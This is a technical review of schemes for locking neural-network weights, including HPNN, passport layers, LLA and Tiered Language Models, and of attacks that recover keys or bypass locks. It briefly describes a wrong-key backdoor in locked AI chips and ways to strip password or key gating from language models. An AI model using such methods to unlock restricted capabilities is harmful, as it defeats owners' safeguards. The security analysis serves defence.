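*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), a lock that needs protected memory only for a short key. The owner puts the weights on a public platform where anyone can download them. An authorised chip uses the key to reverse the signs of certain intermediate values, and without those reversals the network mostly gives wrong answers.

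Four years later another team recovered the complete key from every HPNN-locked network it tested, using only the published weights and queries to one licensed device.

### One secret bit per neuron

A neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies ReLU. HPNN inserts a possible change of sign before the last step:

$$z = (-1)^K (Ax + b), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

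A is the neuron's row of weights and K is its secret bit. For example, if the row is (2, −1) and the bias is −7, the input (5, 1) gives a sum of 10 − 1 − 7 = 2. If K is 0, the neuron outputs 2. If K is 1, the sum becomes −2 and the neuron outputs 0. A wrong bit therefore reverses which inputs activate the neuron.

The owner first chooses the key, then trains the network with the sign changes in place so that the weights adapt to them. The key then goes into tamper-proof memory or a similar security module on the chip. Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) object in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* that a provider who wants a different key for each customer must retrain every model for each customer.

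The algebra suggests that retraining isn't necessary. Reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias, and also switching its key bit, changes nothing:

$$(-1)^{1-K}(-Ax - b) = (-1)^K(Ax+b)$$

An owner can therefore train a network once in the ordinary way, then flip the signs of the weights in the rows whose key bit is 1. Training with the key in place gives the same kind of result, as long as the random starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, as they usually are. The key adds only one unknown sign per locked neuron, although Clifford and colleagues describe HPNN's weights as intrinsically tied to it.

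That makes HPNN a bad choice for a model fine-tuned from a public checkpoint. Suppose the public row is (1.9, −1.1) and the owner publishes (−2, 1). The two rows point in nearly opposite directions, so K must be 1. A thief can recover the whole key by comparing rows this way, without running the network.

### Accuracy without the key

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset. A ten-class classifier that is normally right 90% of the time would be right only 10% to 17% of the time, which is close to guessing.

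When Goldstein and colleagues ran a small HPNN-locked digit classifier with a wrong key, its answers were spread very unevenly over the ten digits, which a thief would notice. They wanted a less noticeable lock, so they proposed swapping filters, or rows and columns within filters, in a network that is already trained. Swapping filters with a 32-bit key lowered the accuracy of the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by about 22, 17 and 62 points. Swapping rows and columns lowered it by at most two points with keys of up to 64 bits. Such a small drop might keep a careless thief from realising that the model is locked, but it also leaves the thief with a good model.

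The evidence on whether HPNN withstands fine-tuning is mixed. Chakraborty and colleagues say it does, but Alam and Mukhopadhyay, who designed the rival scheme Deep-Lock, quote results from the HPNN paper in which an attacker with 10% of the training data reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Both are far above the 10% that guessing would give.

It is unclear how much the locked weights helped. A small network trained from scratch on 10% of Fashion-MNIST would score about as well, so the thief gained little on that dataset. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to judge, because accuracy from 5,000 pictures varies a great deal with the architecture and tuning. According to the team that later broke the scheme, the HPNN paper also found that retraining from a random wrong key took more computation than training from scratch. If so, a thief with data can get a decent model,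 but would do at least as well by training one from scratch.

### The same lock on ordinary circuits

HPNN applies an older idea, logic locking, to neural networks. A company that designs a chip often has to send the design to another company's factory, which could copy it or make extra chips to sell. To prevent this, the designer adds gates controlled by secret key bits and loads the key into each chip after manufacture. Without the key, the circuit computes the wrong function.

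Suppose the real circuit outputs "a and b". The locked version might be

$$y = \big((a \oplus k_1) \wedge b\big) \oplus k_2$$

where ⊕ is XOR and ∧ means "and". The right key is k₁ = 0, k₂ = 0. An attacker who has this design and a working chip can enter a = 0, b = 0, for which the formula gives k₂. The chip outputs 0, so k₂ is 0. For a = 0, b = 1, the formula gives k₁ ⊕ k₂, and the chip outputs 0 again, so k₁ is 0 as well.

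The SAT attack, published in 2015, automates this for large circuits. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The attacker uses the solver to find an input for which some of the remaining keys produce different outputs, tries that input on a working chip and discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's. A single input can eliminate an enormous number of keys. The attack ends when no such input exists, because any remaining key then works.

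Designers responded with locks that make each query less informative. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) explains that many SAT-resistant locks corrupt only a small fraction of the inputs for each wrong key. Most queries therefore give the same answer under almost every key and rule out very few keys. But this also means that a chip with a wrong key gives correct outputs for nearly all inputs. In the paper's attack on locked AI chips, a dishonest factory exploits this by picking a wrong key that makes the chip misclassify one chosen class of inputs, much like a planted backdoor.

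A thief may not need the correct key. *Design Techniques for Enhancing Hardware-Oriented Security Using Obfuscation*, the dissertation of HPNN's first author, describes an attack on a locked many-core processor. The attack finds an approximate key that lets applications run with almost no errors. Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024) at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, attack locked circuits in *Late Breaking Results* by finding several possibly incorrect keys instead of the one correct key. Researchers continue to work on better circuit locks, including one with a security proof in *PSYLOCKE* (Watanabe, Asano and colleagues, 2025).

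The SAT attack doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. A ReLU network works with real numbers, and encoding one for a solver produces a mixed-integer problem far too large to solve all at once. HPNN's designers also had more to protect than a factory's blueprint, because their scheme gives everyone the weights, which turned out to help the attacker.

### Finding a bit with two queries

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, assume an attacker who has downloaded the architecture and all the weights. The attacker can send any input to a licensed device and read its scores or probabilities for each class, but can't read the key from the chip and has no training data. Anyone who buys one device meets these conditions. If all licensed devices share a key, recovering it once unlocks the model for everyone, because ordinary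 software can reverse signs as easily as the chip can.

The attack uses the sharp bend in ReLU. Consider a network with a single neuron:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((-1)^K (x - 1)\big)$$

The weight, 1, and the bias, −1, are public. The bend is at x = 1 for either value of K, so the attacker knows where it is without any queries. The device's outputs on either side of it reveal the key bit:

| Input | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
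|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With several neurons in a layer, the attacker has to change one neuron's input while keeping the others constant. Take the neuron from before, 2x₁ − x₂ − 7, and a second one, 0.5x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (4, 1), the first sum is 0 and the second is 5. Solving two linear equations gives a direction that affects only the first neuron:

$$\begin{aligned}
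(4.06,\ 0.99) &\rightarrow (0.13,\ 5)\\
(3.94,\ 1.01) &\rightarrow (-0.13,\ 5)
\end{aligned}$$

If the device's output differs between (4, 1) and the first of these points, the first neuron's bit is 0. If it differs between (4, 1) and the second, the bit is 1. The second neuron's bit doesn't matter here, because its input stays at 5 or at −5 throughout.

The attack works the same way on deeper layers once the attacker knows the key bits of all earlier layers. Li and colleagues prove that the location of a neuron's bend depends on the weights up to its own layer and on the key bits of earlier layers, but not on the key bits of its own layer. The attacker can therefore find a bend using only the downloaded copy. They pick a random line through the input space, find two points on it where the neuron's sum has opposite signs, and repeatedly halve the interval between them. Near the bend, the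 earlier layers act as a single matrix because each ReLU in them is either on or off. The attacker computes this matrix, solves for the right direction, and queries the device at the bend and on both sides of it.

Each key bit thus takes only a few queries, and a longer key adds to the work instead of multiplying it.

### When the algebra fails

The direction that the attacker needs doesn't always exist. With two inputs and three neurons, keeping two of the neurons constant usually fixes both inputs, so the third can't change either. The same happens in a deep network wherever a layer is wider than an earlier layer. Inactive neurons make the problem worse because they pass nothing on, and in a randomly initialised network about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for any given input.

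A change can also disappear before it reaches the output if every path from the neuron runs through an inactive one. This is rare because most neurons feed many others, and when it happens, the attacker can try another point on the bend.

Li and colleagues use machine learning to recover the remaining bits. They replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and keep all the weights fixed. They then query the device with random inputs and train these numbers in the ordinary way until the downloaded copy's outputs are similar to the device's. A positive result means K = 0, and a negative one means K = 1.

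Training can get some bits wrong, and a single wrong bit would make the calculations wrong for every later layer. The attacker therefore checks each layer before moving on by testing whether the next layer's bends are where the recovered bits predict. Suppose the one-neuron example has a second neuron that computes ReLU(h − 0.5), where h is the first neuron's output. The second neuron bends at x = 1.5 if K is 0 and at x = 0.5 if K is 1. An attacker who believes that K is 0 queries the device at a few points around 1.5. If the outputs lie on a straight line, the guess was probably wrong.

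In a real network, the attacker does this for all the neurons in the next layer and accepts the key bits if most of the expected bends appear. For the last hidden layer, they compare the final outputs directly. If the check fails, they reverse the bits that were least certain after training, first one at a time and then in larger combinations.

Li and colleagues also prove that the procedure always ends with a correct key. But in the worst case, the procedure may have to try every combination of bits in a layer. The proof also assumes that the check is never wrong, although the check is a majority vote. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the attack is practical.

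### Every bit recovered

Li and colleagues locked four kinds of image classifier with keys of different lengths and attacked them on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases. MLP is a plain network with two hidden layers, LeNet is a small digit classifier, and the transformer is a Vision Transformer variant that uses ReLU. The wrong-key column shows the average over 16 random keys.

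| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Bits found by learning alone | Full attack, time | Full attack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100% | 0.18 s | 156 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 0.25 s | 252 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 6.48 s | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 7.49 s | 1,262 |
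| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10.02 s | 1,464 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 256 s | 17,296 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 s | 28,096 |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 s | 122,744 |
| Transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 954 s | 12,864 |
| Transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 s | 18,912 |
| Transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 s | 95,808 |

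The MLP is easy to attack because each layer is narrower than the one before, so the algebra never fails. Its query counts equal three per key bit plus 60. The other networks all widen at some point. For ResNet-18 and the transformer, checking and correcting bits took most of the time, since learning alone did little better than random guessing. The slowest attack still took less than two hours.

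The second weakness, shown in the wrong-key column, is that a random key lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points on ResNet-18 and the transformer, so a thief had no reason to attack the lock. On the MLP, 128 key bits covered 40% of the 320 hidden neurons, and wrong keys were useless. ResNet-18 has thousands of channels, so 196 key bits could change only a small part of what it computes.

The case against HPNN also has a gap, because Li and colleagues didn't test a large network with a lock strong enough to make it useless without the key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported drops of more than 73 points, so they must have disturbed their networks far more than Li and colleagues disturbed ResNet-18. Locking a large network that heavily might take thousands of bits, and the attack slowed sharply as keys grew. Going from 128 to 196 bits multiplied the queries by more than four for ResNet-18 and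 by five for the transformer.

### Recovering signs without the weights

Cryptographers have partly filled that gap while working on a harder problem, which is to copy a network using only queries, with no weights to start from. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), an attack on a defence against such copying, explains that they work in two steps. First, the familiar search for each neuron's bend recovers its weights up to an unknown factor. This doesn't show which side of the bend is active, so they have to find the neuron's sign separately. HPNN's published weights already give a thief the result of the first step, and the key consists of the signs found in the second.

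Early extraction attacks searched through combinations of signs, which takes exponentially longer as layers get wider. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) avoided this exponential growth in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. One of their methods, the "neuron wiggle", makes a small change to the input, chosen to affect the target neuron as strongly as possible, and uses statistics on the outputs to tell on which side the neuron is active. The other neurons don't have to stay constant. They demonstrated sign recovery on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 2,048 signs, about ten times as many as in the largest HPNN test.

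Signs can be recovered even if a device returns only the most likely label, rather than the scores that Li and colleagues' attack needs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed how in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. They estimated that a server with 256 processor cores could do this for four hidden layers in about 8.5 hours. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improved the statistics so that errors fall mainly among the least certain signs, and recovered all the signs exactly without an exponential search.

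Copying a network is still hard for an attacker who doesn't have the weights either. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete copies from labels only, but the networks had just four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the attack needed many queries. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. An owner who kept the weights secret would therefore be much safer than one who published them under HPNN. All these attacks are on fully connected ReLU networks, so they don't show how well a heavily locked ResNet or transformer would resist attack.

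### Other places to put the key

Li and colleagues argue that changing the details of HPNN wouldn't help. A designer could use the key to multiply a neuron's value instead of reversing its sign. But for a positive factor c,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so the attacker can treat the factor as part of the next layer's weights and look for it there. A key bit that changes a single weight or bias moves only that neuron's bend and leaves its neighbours alone. One placed in a convolutional or pooling layer has an equally local effect. In each case the attacker can still work on a small part of the network at a time. The argument is plausible, though it takes up only a few sentences and Li and colleagues ran no experiments on the variants.

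They proposed building key bits into the arithmetic units of AI chips instead. Each bit would then affect many calculations, so an attacker couldn't isolate its effect as easily.

The same team presented its own lock for language models in *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Language models are harder to lock because they tolerate so much damage. When the team applied HPNN's sign changes to four models with four or eight billion weights, performance fell only slightly in most configurations. The team therefore targeted the outliers, on which language models depend heavily.

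LLA changes one feed-forward module, the part of a transformer layer that expands each token's vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result again. It picks the expanded values that contribute most to the outliers, mixes them with a rotation like the one that spreads outliers in FHE, and then shuffles them in groups of 16, in an order that the key determines. Without the mixing, an attacker could put the few decisive values back in place and ignore the others. The owner adjusts the published weights so that the rotation and shuffle cancel out on a chip with the right key.

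The shuffling hardware comes after the chip's main grid of multipliers, which can stay as it is. A key of 7,168 bits, enough for 2,048 values, adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Without the key, the models became unusable in every configuration.

Li and colleagues attacked LLA with the learning method, giving each attempt two hours on one graphics card. The attack put at most 86% of the values back in place when LLA shuffled 256 of them, and at most 38% when it shuffled 8,192. When they used HPNN-style sign changes in the same position, the attack recovered the whole key for one of the models. They argue that the bend-by-bend attack can't work on LLA because all the key bits are in one layer that is wider than its input, and the mixing ties the bits together.

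Two hours is a short time to spend on a valuable model, and there may be easier attacks. A thief could ignore the key and retrain the weights that follow the shuffle. In an eight-billion-weight model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 2,048 shuffled values, those are about 8.4 million weights, or 0.1% of the total. Li and colleagues say that training with a wrong key can take more computing than training from scratch, but they give no measurements. They concede that a well-equipped attacker could replace the whole locked module by distillation.

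As with the cat map, the protection would probably fail if the original model were a public checkpoint. The shuffle reorders the rows of the published weights. If the published parameters include the mixing matrix, an attacker could apply the same mixing to the original model and match its rows to the published ones to recover the shuffle.

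## Passport layers and language models with key-gated abilities

HPNN and LLA need special chips. Other locks run on ordinary processors and use a secret image, a list of positions or a password as the key. A thief can run the same software, so the protection depends on how hard it is to replace the missing key.

### How a passport sets the scale and bias

In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) forged a second watermark for an already watermarked network in about 50 seconds, and the detection test accepted it. The network's accuracy did not change, so measuring it would not reveal the forgery. To fix this weakness, they proposed a proof of ownership that the network needs in order to work, which they called a passport.

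Most image classifiers normalise each channel after a convolution, then multiply it by a scale γ and add a bias β. An ordinary network stores these numbers with its weights. A passport layer leaves them out and computes them from the layer's weights W and two secret inputs:

$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma),\qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta),\qquad \text{output} = \gamma\,(W * x) + \beta$$

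Here * is convolution and Avg takes the average over all positions in the picture. With the small matrix from the first section, whose rows are (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), the averaging and normalising can be left out. Let the passport be P_γ = (1, 1) and P_β = (−1, 0). Multiplying each by W gives scales of (1, 3.5) and biases of (−2, −0.5). The input (4, 1) gives Wx = (7, 5) as before, and the layer's output is

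$$(1\cdot 7 - 2,\;\; 3.5\cdot 5 - 0.5) = (5,\ 17)$$

A thief who tries P_γ = (−1, 1) gets scales of (−3, 2.5) and an output of (−23, 12). ReLU then sets the first value to zero, so the next layer receives (0, 12) instead of (5, 17).

Fan and colleagues made their passports by feeding 20 images through a trained network and recording the values inside it. For each passport layer, they used the values from one randomly chosen image. With three passport layers there are only 20³ = 8,000 combinations, so the owner has to keep the images themselves secret.

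The owner can also hide a message in the signs of the scales. During training, a penalty pushes each scale towards a chosen sign and away from zero:

$$R = \sum_i \max(0.1 - \gamma_i b_i,\ 0),\qquad b_i = \pm 1$$

If plus is read as 1 and minus as 0, the signs − + + + − + − − spell 01110100, the ASCII code for the letter "t". A layer with 256 channels can hold 32 letters.

### Who gets the passport

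Fan and colleagues describe three ways of using passports. In the first, the only one that controls use, the owner gives every customer the passport along with the network. This made the network about 10% slower because the program recomputed the scales and biases on every run. But they don't depend on the input image, so a program could compute them once and store them. A dishonest customer could do the same and pass on an ordinary network that needs no passport.

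In the second scheme, the owner trains the network to work with both passport layers and ordinary ones, which roughly doubles the training time. Customers get the ordinary version, and the owner keeps the passport for a possible court case. The third adds a watermark based on secret test images, so the owner can check a suspicious online service before demanding to see its weights.

The table shows accuracy under the first arrangement. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For the last column, an attacker with all the training data kept the weights fixed and tried to work out the scales and biases.

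| Network and dataset | No passport layers | Right passport | Random passport | Reverse-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 90.91% | about 10% | at most 84% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85% | 94.62% | about 10% | at most 70% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26% | 68.31% | about 1% | at most 44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25% | 75.52% | about 1% | at most 38% |

A network given a random passport does no better than guessing, but a nearly correct passport works much better. When Fan and colleagues garbled several letters of the hidden message, AlexNet still reached 82.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

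### Training a substitute

The passport affects the network only through the scales and biases, so the effective secret is much smaller than the passport. In Fan and colleagues' AlexNet, the three passport layers have 896 channels, each with one scale and one bias, so a thief lacks 1,792 numbers and has the other 2.5 million or so in the stolen file. The thief can also see where the missing numbers belong, because the normalisation layers there have no scales or biases.

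In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained replacements for the missing scales and biases. They set every scale to 1 and every bias to 0, kept the stolen weights fixed, and trained on at most 10% of the original data in most of their tests.

Plain training has trouble with scales that need to change sign. On its way from positive to negative, a scale passes through zero, where its channel is silent and training has almost nothing to go on. Chen and colleagues therefore put a small network in front of the scales:

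$$\gamma'' = \gamma + V_2\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(V_1\gamma + c_1) + c_2$$

LeakyReLU is a version of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Training adjusts the matrices V₁ and V₂ and the constants c₁ and c₂ along with γ, so one small change can move many scales at once and flip the signs of some. After training, the thief computes γ″ once, stores it as the layer's scales and discards the small network.

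The table compares this with training the scales and biases directly. Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs in 256 categories.

| Network and dataset | Share of training data | With the passport | Direct training | With the small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.20% | 64.82% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% |
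| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.05% | 53.91% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% | 55.43% | 24.93% | 47.85% |

For CIFAR-100, 2% of the data is 1,000 pictures, or ten per class. That is too few to train a classifier to 70% accuracy from scratch, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the stolen weights. The attack also worked with pictures the owner had never used. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked it with the other 10,000. Its accuracy was 93.12% with the passport and 92.17% after the attack, without the passport. When the attack used only 2,000 of those pictures, accuracy was 85.67%.

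Even direct training did far better than the earlier tests had suggested, so much of the apparent security evidently came from the weak attack used in those tests. On CIFAR-100, direct training brought ResNet-18 to 70.73% accuracy with a tenth of the data, while Fan and colleagues had reached at most 38% with all of it.

The result also undermines passports as proof of ownership. In one attack on AlexNet, 80% of the new scales had the opposite sign to the owner's, and accuracy fell by less than one point. A thief can therefore present a working network that carries a different hidden message. In the original design, the thief can also compute a matching passport, because the scales depend linearly on the passport. In the small example, solving 2a − b = 1 and 0.5a + 3b = 3.5 for scales of (1, 3.5) gives the passport (1, 1). A court would then see two claimants who both pass the test. A dated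 record of the original passport, deposited before the network went on sale, would probably help the owner more than the test does.

### Repairs with hash functions

*Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) ties the hidden message to the passport. The owner runs the passport through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of bits, and trains the scales so that their signs match those bits. Finding a file that hashes to a given string is practically impossible, so a forger can't choose the signs first and then look for a passport that fits. They have to start with a passport and make the scales' signs match its hash.

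Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Steganographic Passport*, tested how much a hash helps. Their scheme also uses one, and it hides each customer's identity in a copy of the passport image so the owner can check who holds a licence. They let the attacker steal 10% of the training data and both versions of the network, with and without passport layers. They also adapted Chen and colleagues' attack to the hash. Two older schemes without a hash failed in every case.

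The hashed schemes resisted forgery well on AlexNet, where a forged passport reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 53.16% for Liu and colleagues' scheme and 16.11% for Cui and colleagues'. On ResNet-18, however, the forger matched every sign and kept accuracy at 94.24% and 92.87%, respectively. Cui and colleagues would reject the second forgery because they also require the accuracies of the network's two versions to be within 0.05 percentage points of each other, and these differed by 1.83. An ownership test that depends on such a narrow margin is fragile. When Cui and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU in their scheme, the forged version reached 91.93% accuracy, again with every sign matched.

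A thief can still use the network under these two schemes, because the version that customers receive needs no passport. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) makes the network depend on a passport again. It uses a chameleon hash, a function for which the holder of a secret key can find many inputs that give the same output. The owner can therefore give each customer a different passport, all of which lead to the same hidden message. The owner also adjusts a small part of each customer's network to fit their passport, which requires no training data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five customers, each customer's ResNet-18 roughly matched the unprotected network's 95% accuracy when used with its own passport, but scored below 21% with another customer's.

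The hash matters for proving a claim but isn't used to classify pictures. The scales and biases in Xu and colleagues' design are still constants once the passport is fixed, so a customer can compute them and give away a network that needs no passport. In principle, a thief without a passport can also train them directly, as Chen and colleagues did, and ignore the hash.

### Two language models in one file

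A developer may want to make most of a language model's abilities public and restrict the rest, such as advanced knowledge of virology. Earlier researchers trained models to use certain abilities only when a password appeared in the prompt, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples restored those abilities without the password. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead put the key into the arrangement of the weights, creating what they call a Tiered Language Model.

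Anyone can download the weights and run them unchanged, which is the public configuration. The key is a list of swaps between layers. Some swaps exchange whole attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, but most exchange single neurons in the feed-forward modules. In the smaller of two test models, which has 180 million weights, the key contains two head swaps and 878 neuron swaps, which together affect about 5% of the weights.

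A toy model with two layers shows how the same numbers can compute something else. One neuron adds 2·ReLU(x) to its input x, and the other adds ReLU(x − 5). For an input of 2, the public order gives

$$2 \rightarrow 2 + 4 = 6 \rightarrow 6 + 1 = 7$$

With the neurons swapped, it becomes

$$2 \rightarrow 2 + 0 = 2 \rightarrow 2 + 4 = 6$$

The owner can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an existing open model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The owner has to choose the key before training the model, and the training has two stages.

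In the first stage, both configurations learn to predict ordinary English text. Training updates the swappable weights using only the keyed configuration's errors, and all the other weights using the errors of both. Because the public configuration's errors don't change the swappable weights, that configuration learns to rely little on them.

In the second stage, the owner freezes the other 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data, using the keyed configuration. This also changes the public model, so the training minimises

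$$L = \text{loss}_{\text{keyed}}(\text{private data}) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{public}}^{\text{before}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{public}}^{\text{now}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions on ordinary text have moved since the first stage.

### The gap between the tiers

El Feghali and colleagues tested this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. They took a model with 650 million weights and trained its keyed configuration on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration steadily improved at predicting Spanish, while the public configuration didn't improve, and neither got worse at English.

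They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. With another language model judging the answers, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the configurations with each other. In a third test, the keyed version of the smaller model learned the age, job, hobby and salary of 400 invented people and recalled all of them, while the public version recalled none.

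The public model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to predict English equally well. Training both configurations at every step roughly doubles the computation. Training the keyed one only at every twentieth step adds about 5%, and it then predicts English almost as well. The key for the smaller model takes up about 6 kilobytes if stored efficiently.

An owner can also use several keys. El Feghali and colleagues used three to teach one model German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each higher key also unlocked the lower levels, and the public model's English hardly changed.

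### Guessing the swaps

A 6-kilobyte key has about 48,000 bits, so nobody could find it by blind guessing. El Feghali and colleagues also tested partial keys by applying random portions of the correct swaps to the model that had memorised the 400 people. The model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were in place. On this evidence, an attacker who watches the model's recall would learn little from a partly correct guess.

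However, recall of exact facts may be too coarse a measure. The keyed configuration is also good at ordinary English, and English text is easy to get, so an attacker could try one swap at a time and measure small changes in how well the model predicts it. If right swaps affected the predictions differently from wrong ones, the attacker could find the key piece by piece, as with several scrambled layers in Chaotic Weights. El Feghali and colleagues didn't report this measurement for partial keys. They offer no proof of security, and acknowledge that a structured search for the swaps, or an analysis of the values inside the running model, might work better than the attacks they tried.

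The weights reveal part of the secret, because training leaves many swappable neurons with unusually small weights. An attacker who knew how many swappable neurons there were could pick that many with the smallest weights, and about 54% of the picks would be right. This wouldn't reveal which neurons swap with each other. If the owner also published the model from before the second stage, comparing the two versions would reveal every swappable weight that the private training changed, because all the other weights stay frozen. Publishing two updates of the same model with different private training would have the same effect.

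In the fine-tuning test, the attacker trained the public configuration on the details of 200 of the 400 people. The model learned those details but recalled nothing about the other 200 people, even after 100 passes through the data. An ordinary model that had never seen any of the people did just as well, so the hidden knowledge gave the attacker no advantage.

This is a proper comparison, but using facts about invented people favors the defender. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help a model predict another's, whereas learning a little Spanish helps it learn the rest of the language. Advanced virology is also partly a skill. A more demanding test would fine-tune the public configuration on a small amount of Spanish and check whether it learns faster than an ordinary model. El Feghali and colleagues ran their attacks only on the facts about invented people, and their larger model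 has less than a tenth as many weights as Llama-3-8B.

A leaked key would also be hard to replace. Any authorised user could pass on the list of swaps, and the owner can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### A lock in the program around the model

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) puts the lock in the software that runs the model. Khan fine-tuned small open language models on two versions of each example, one with a key before the question and a normal answer, and one with no key and a marker meaning "blocked" instead of an answer. General questions, programming and mathematics each have a separate key.

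A piece of code just before the model's output layer adds a second barrier. The output layer turns a list of internal values h into a score for every possible next token. Without a valid key, the code first scrambles h by reordering its entries, flipping some signs and applying a few reflections. Written as a matrix T, the scrambling has an exact inverse, so with a valid key the code can cancel it:

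$$h\,T\,T^{-1} = h$$

For each request, the code derives a new T from a secret on the server. In tests with six prompts, changing T did not change the authorised answers, as intended.

The version based on Llama 3.2, with three billion weights, had a perplexity of 31 with the key and 1.25 million without it. The right key unlocked its kind of task for at least 91% of prompts, while a wrong key unlocked it for at most 10%. The tests used samples of about 20 examples, so the accuracy figures are rough. The added code slowed the models by about 40%.

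The useless output without a key is little evidence that the model is protected against theft, because in normal operation the program doesn't run the model for a request without a key and just returns the marker. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass or remove the added code, that a trusted service handles the keys, and that the server's secret stays safe.

A thief who has the weights and can run their own code can ignore these conditions. An authorised request ends up with the original h, so the thief can delete the scrambling step and send h straight to the output layer. The model would still tend to answer with the marker when a prompt has no key, because it was trained to. The thief could block the marker, as Khan's program does for authorised users, or remove this behaviour with a little fine-tuning. Khan didn't test these attacks, but the earlier password locks failed in a similar way.

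Tiered Language Models are better protected because the published file omits the list of swaps, and an attacker can't get it by deleting code. K-OTG hides nothing comparable from someone who has the complete model. It can control access on the owner's server, but an ordinary login check could refuse the same requests without slowing the model down.

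## Models bound to one chip: physical fingerprints, ageing and triggers

An authorised user can pass on a passport or a list of swaps as easily as the model file. Binding the model to a chip is meant to prevent this by deriving the key from a physical property of the hardware, which the user can't send as a file.

A scheme that binds a model to one chip can fail however good its key is. In October 2025, a team broke one of these schemes in about seven minutes without touching the part of the chip that produced the key.

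### A key from manufacturing flaws

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses manufacturing variations to produce a key particular to one chip. Many PUFs use SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. The two halves of an SRAM cell are never perfectly balanced, so many cells start with the same value every time the chip is switched on. Other cells start with values that are closer to random, as Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen explain in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015). The manufacturer therefore switches the chip on several times and notes which cells are stable, a step called enrolment.

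*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) compares 37 PUFs that software can operate on existing hardware. In the designs based on SRAM start-up values, two chips differed in roughly 43% to 51% of their bits, close to the 50% expected by chance. Repeated readings of the same chip differed in at most about 10% of bits.

The final key is usually the output of a hash function or something similar, so even one wrong input bit spoils the whole key, as *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) points out. The usual remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which corrects the errors using public "helper data".

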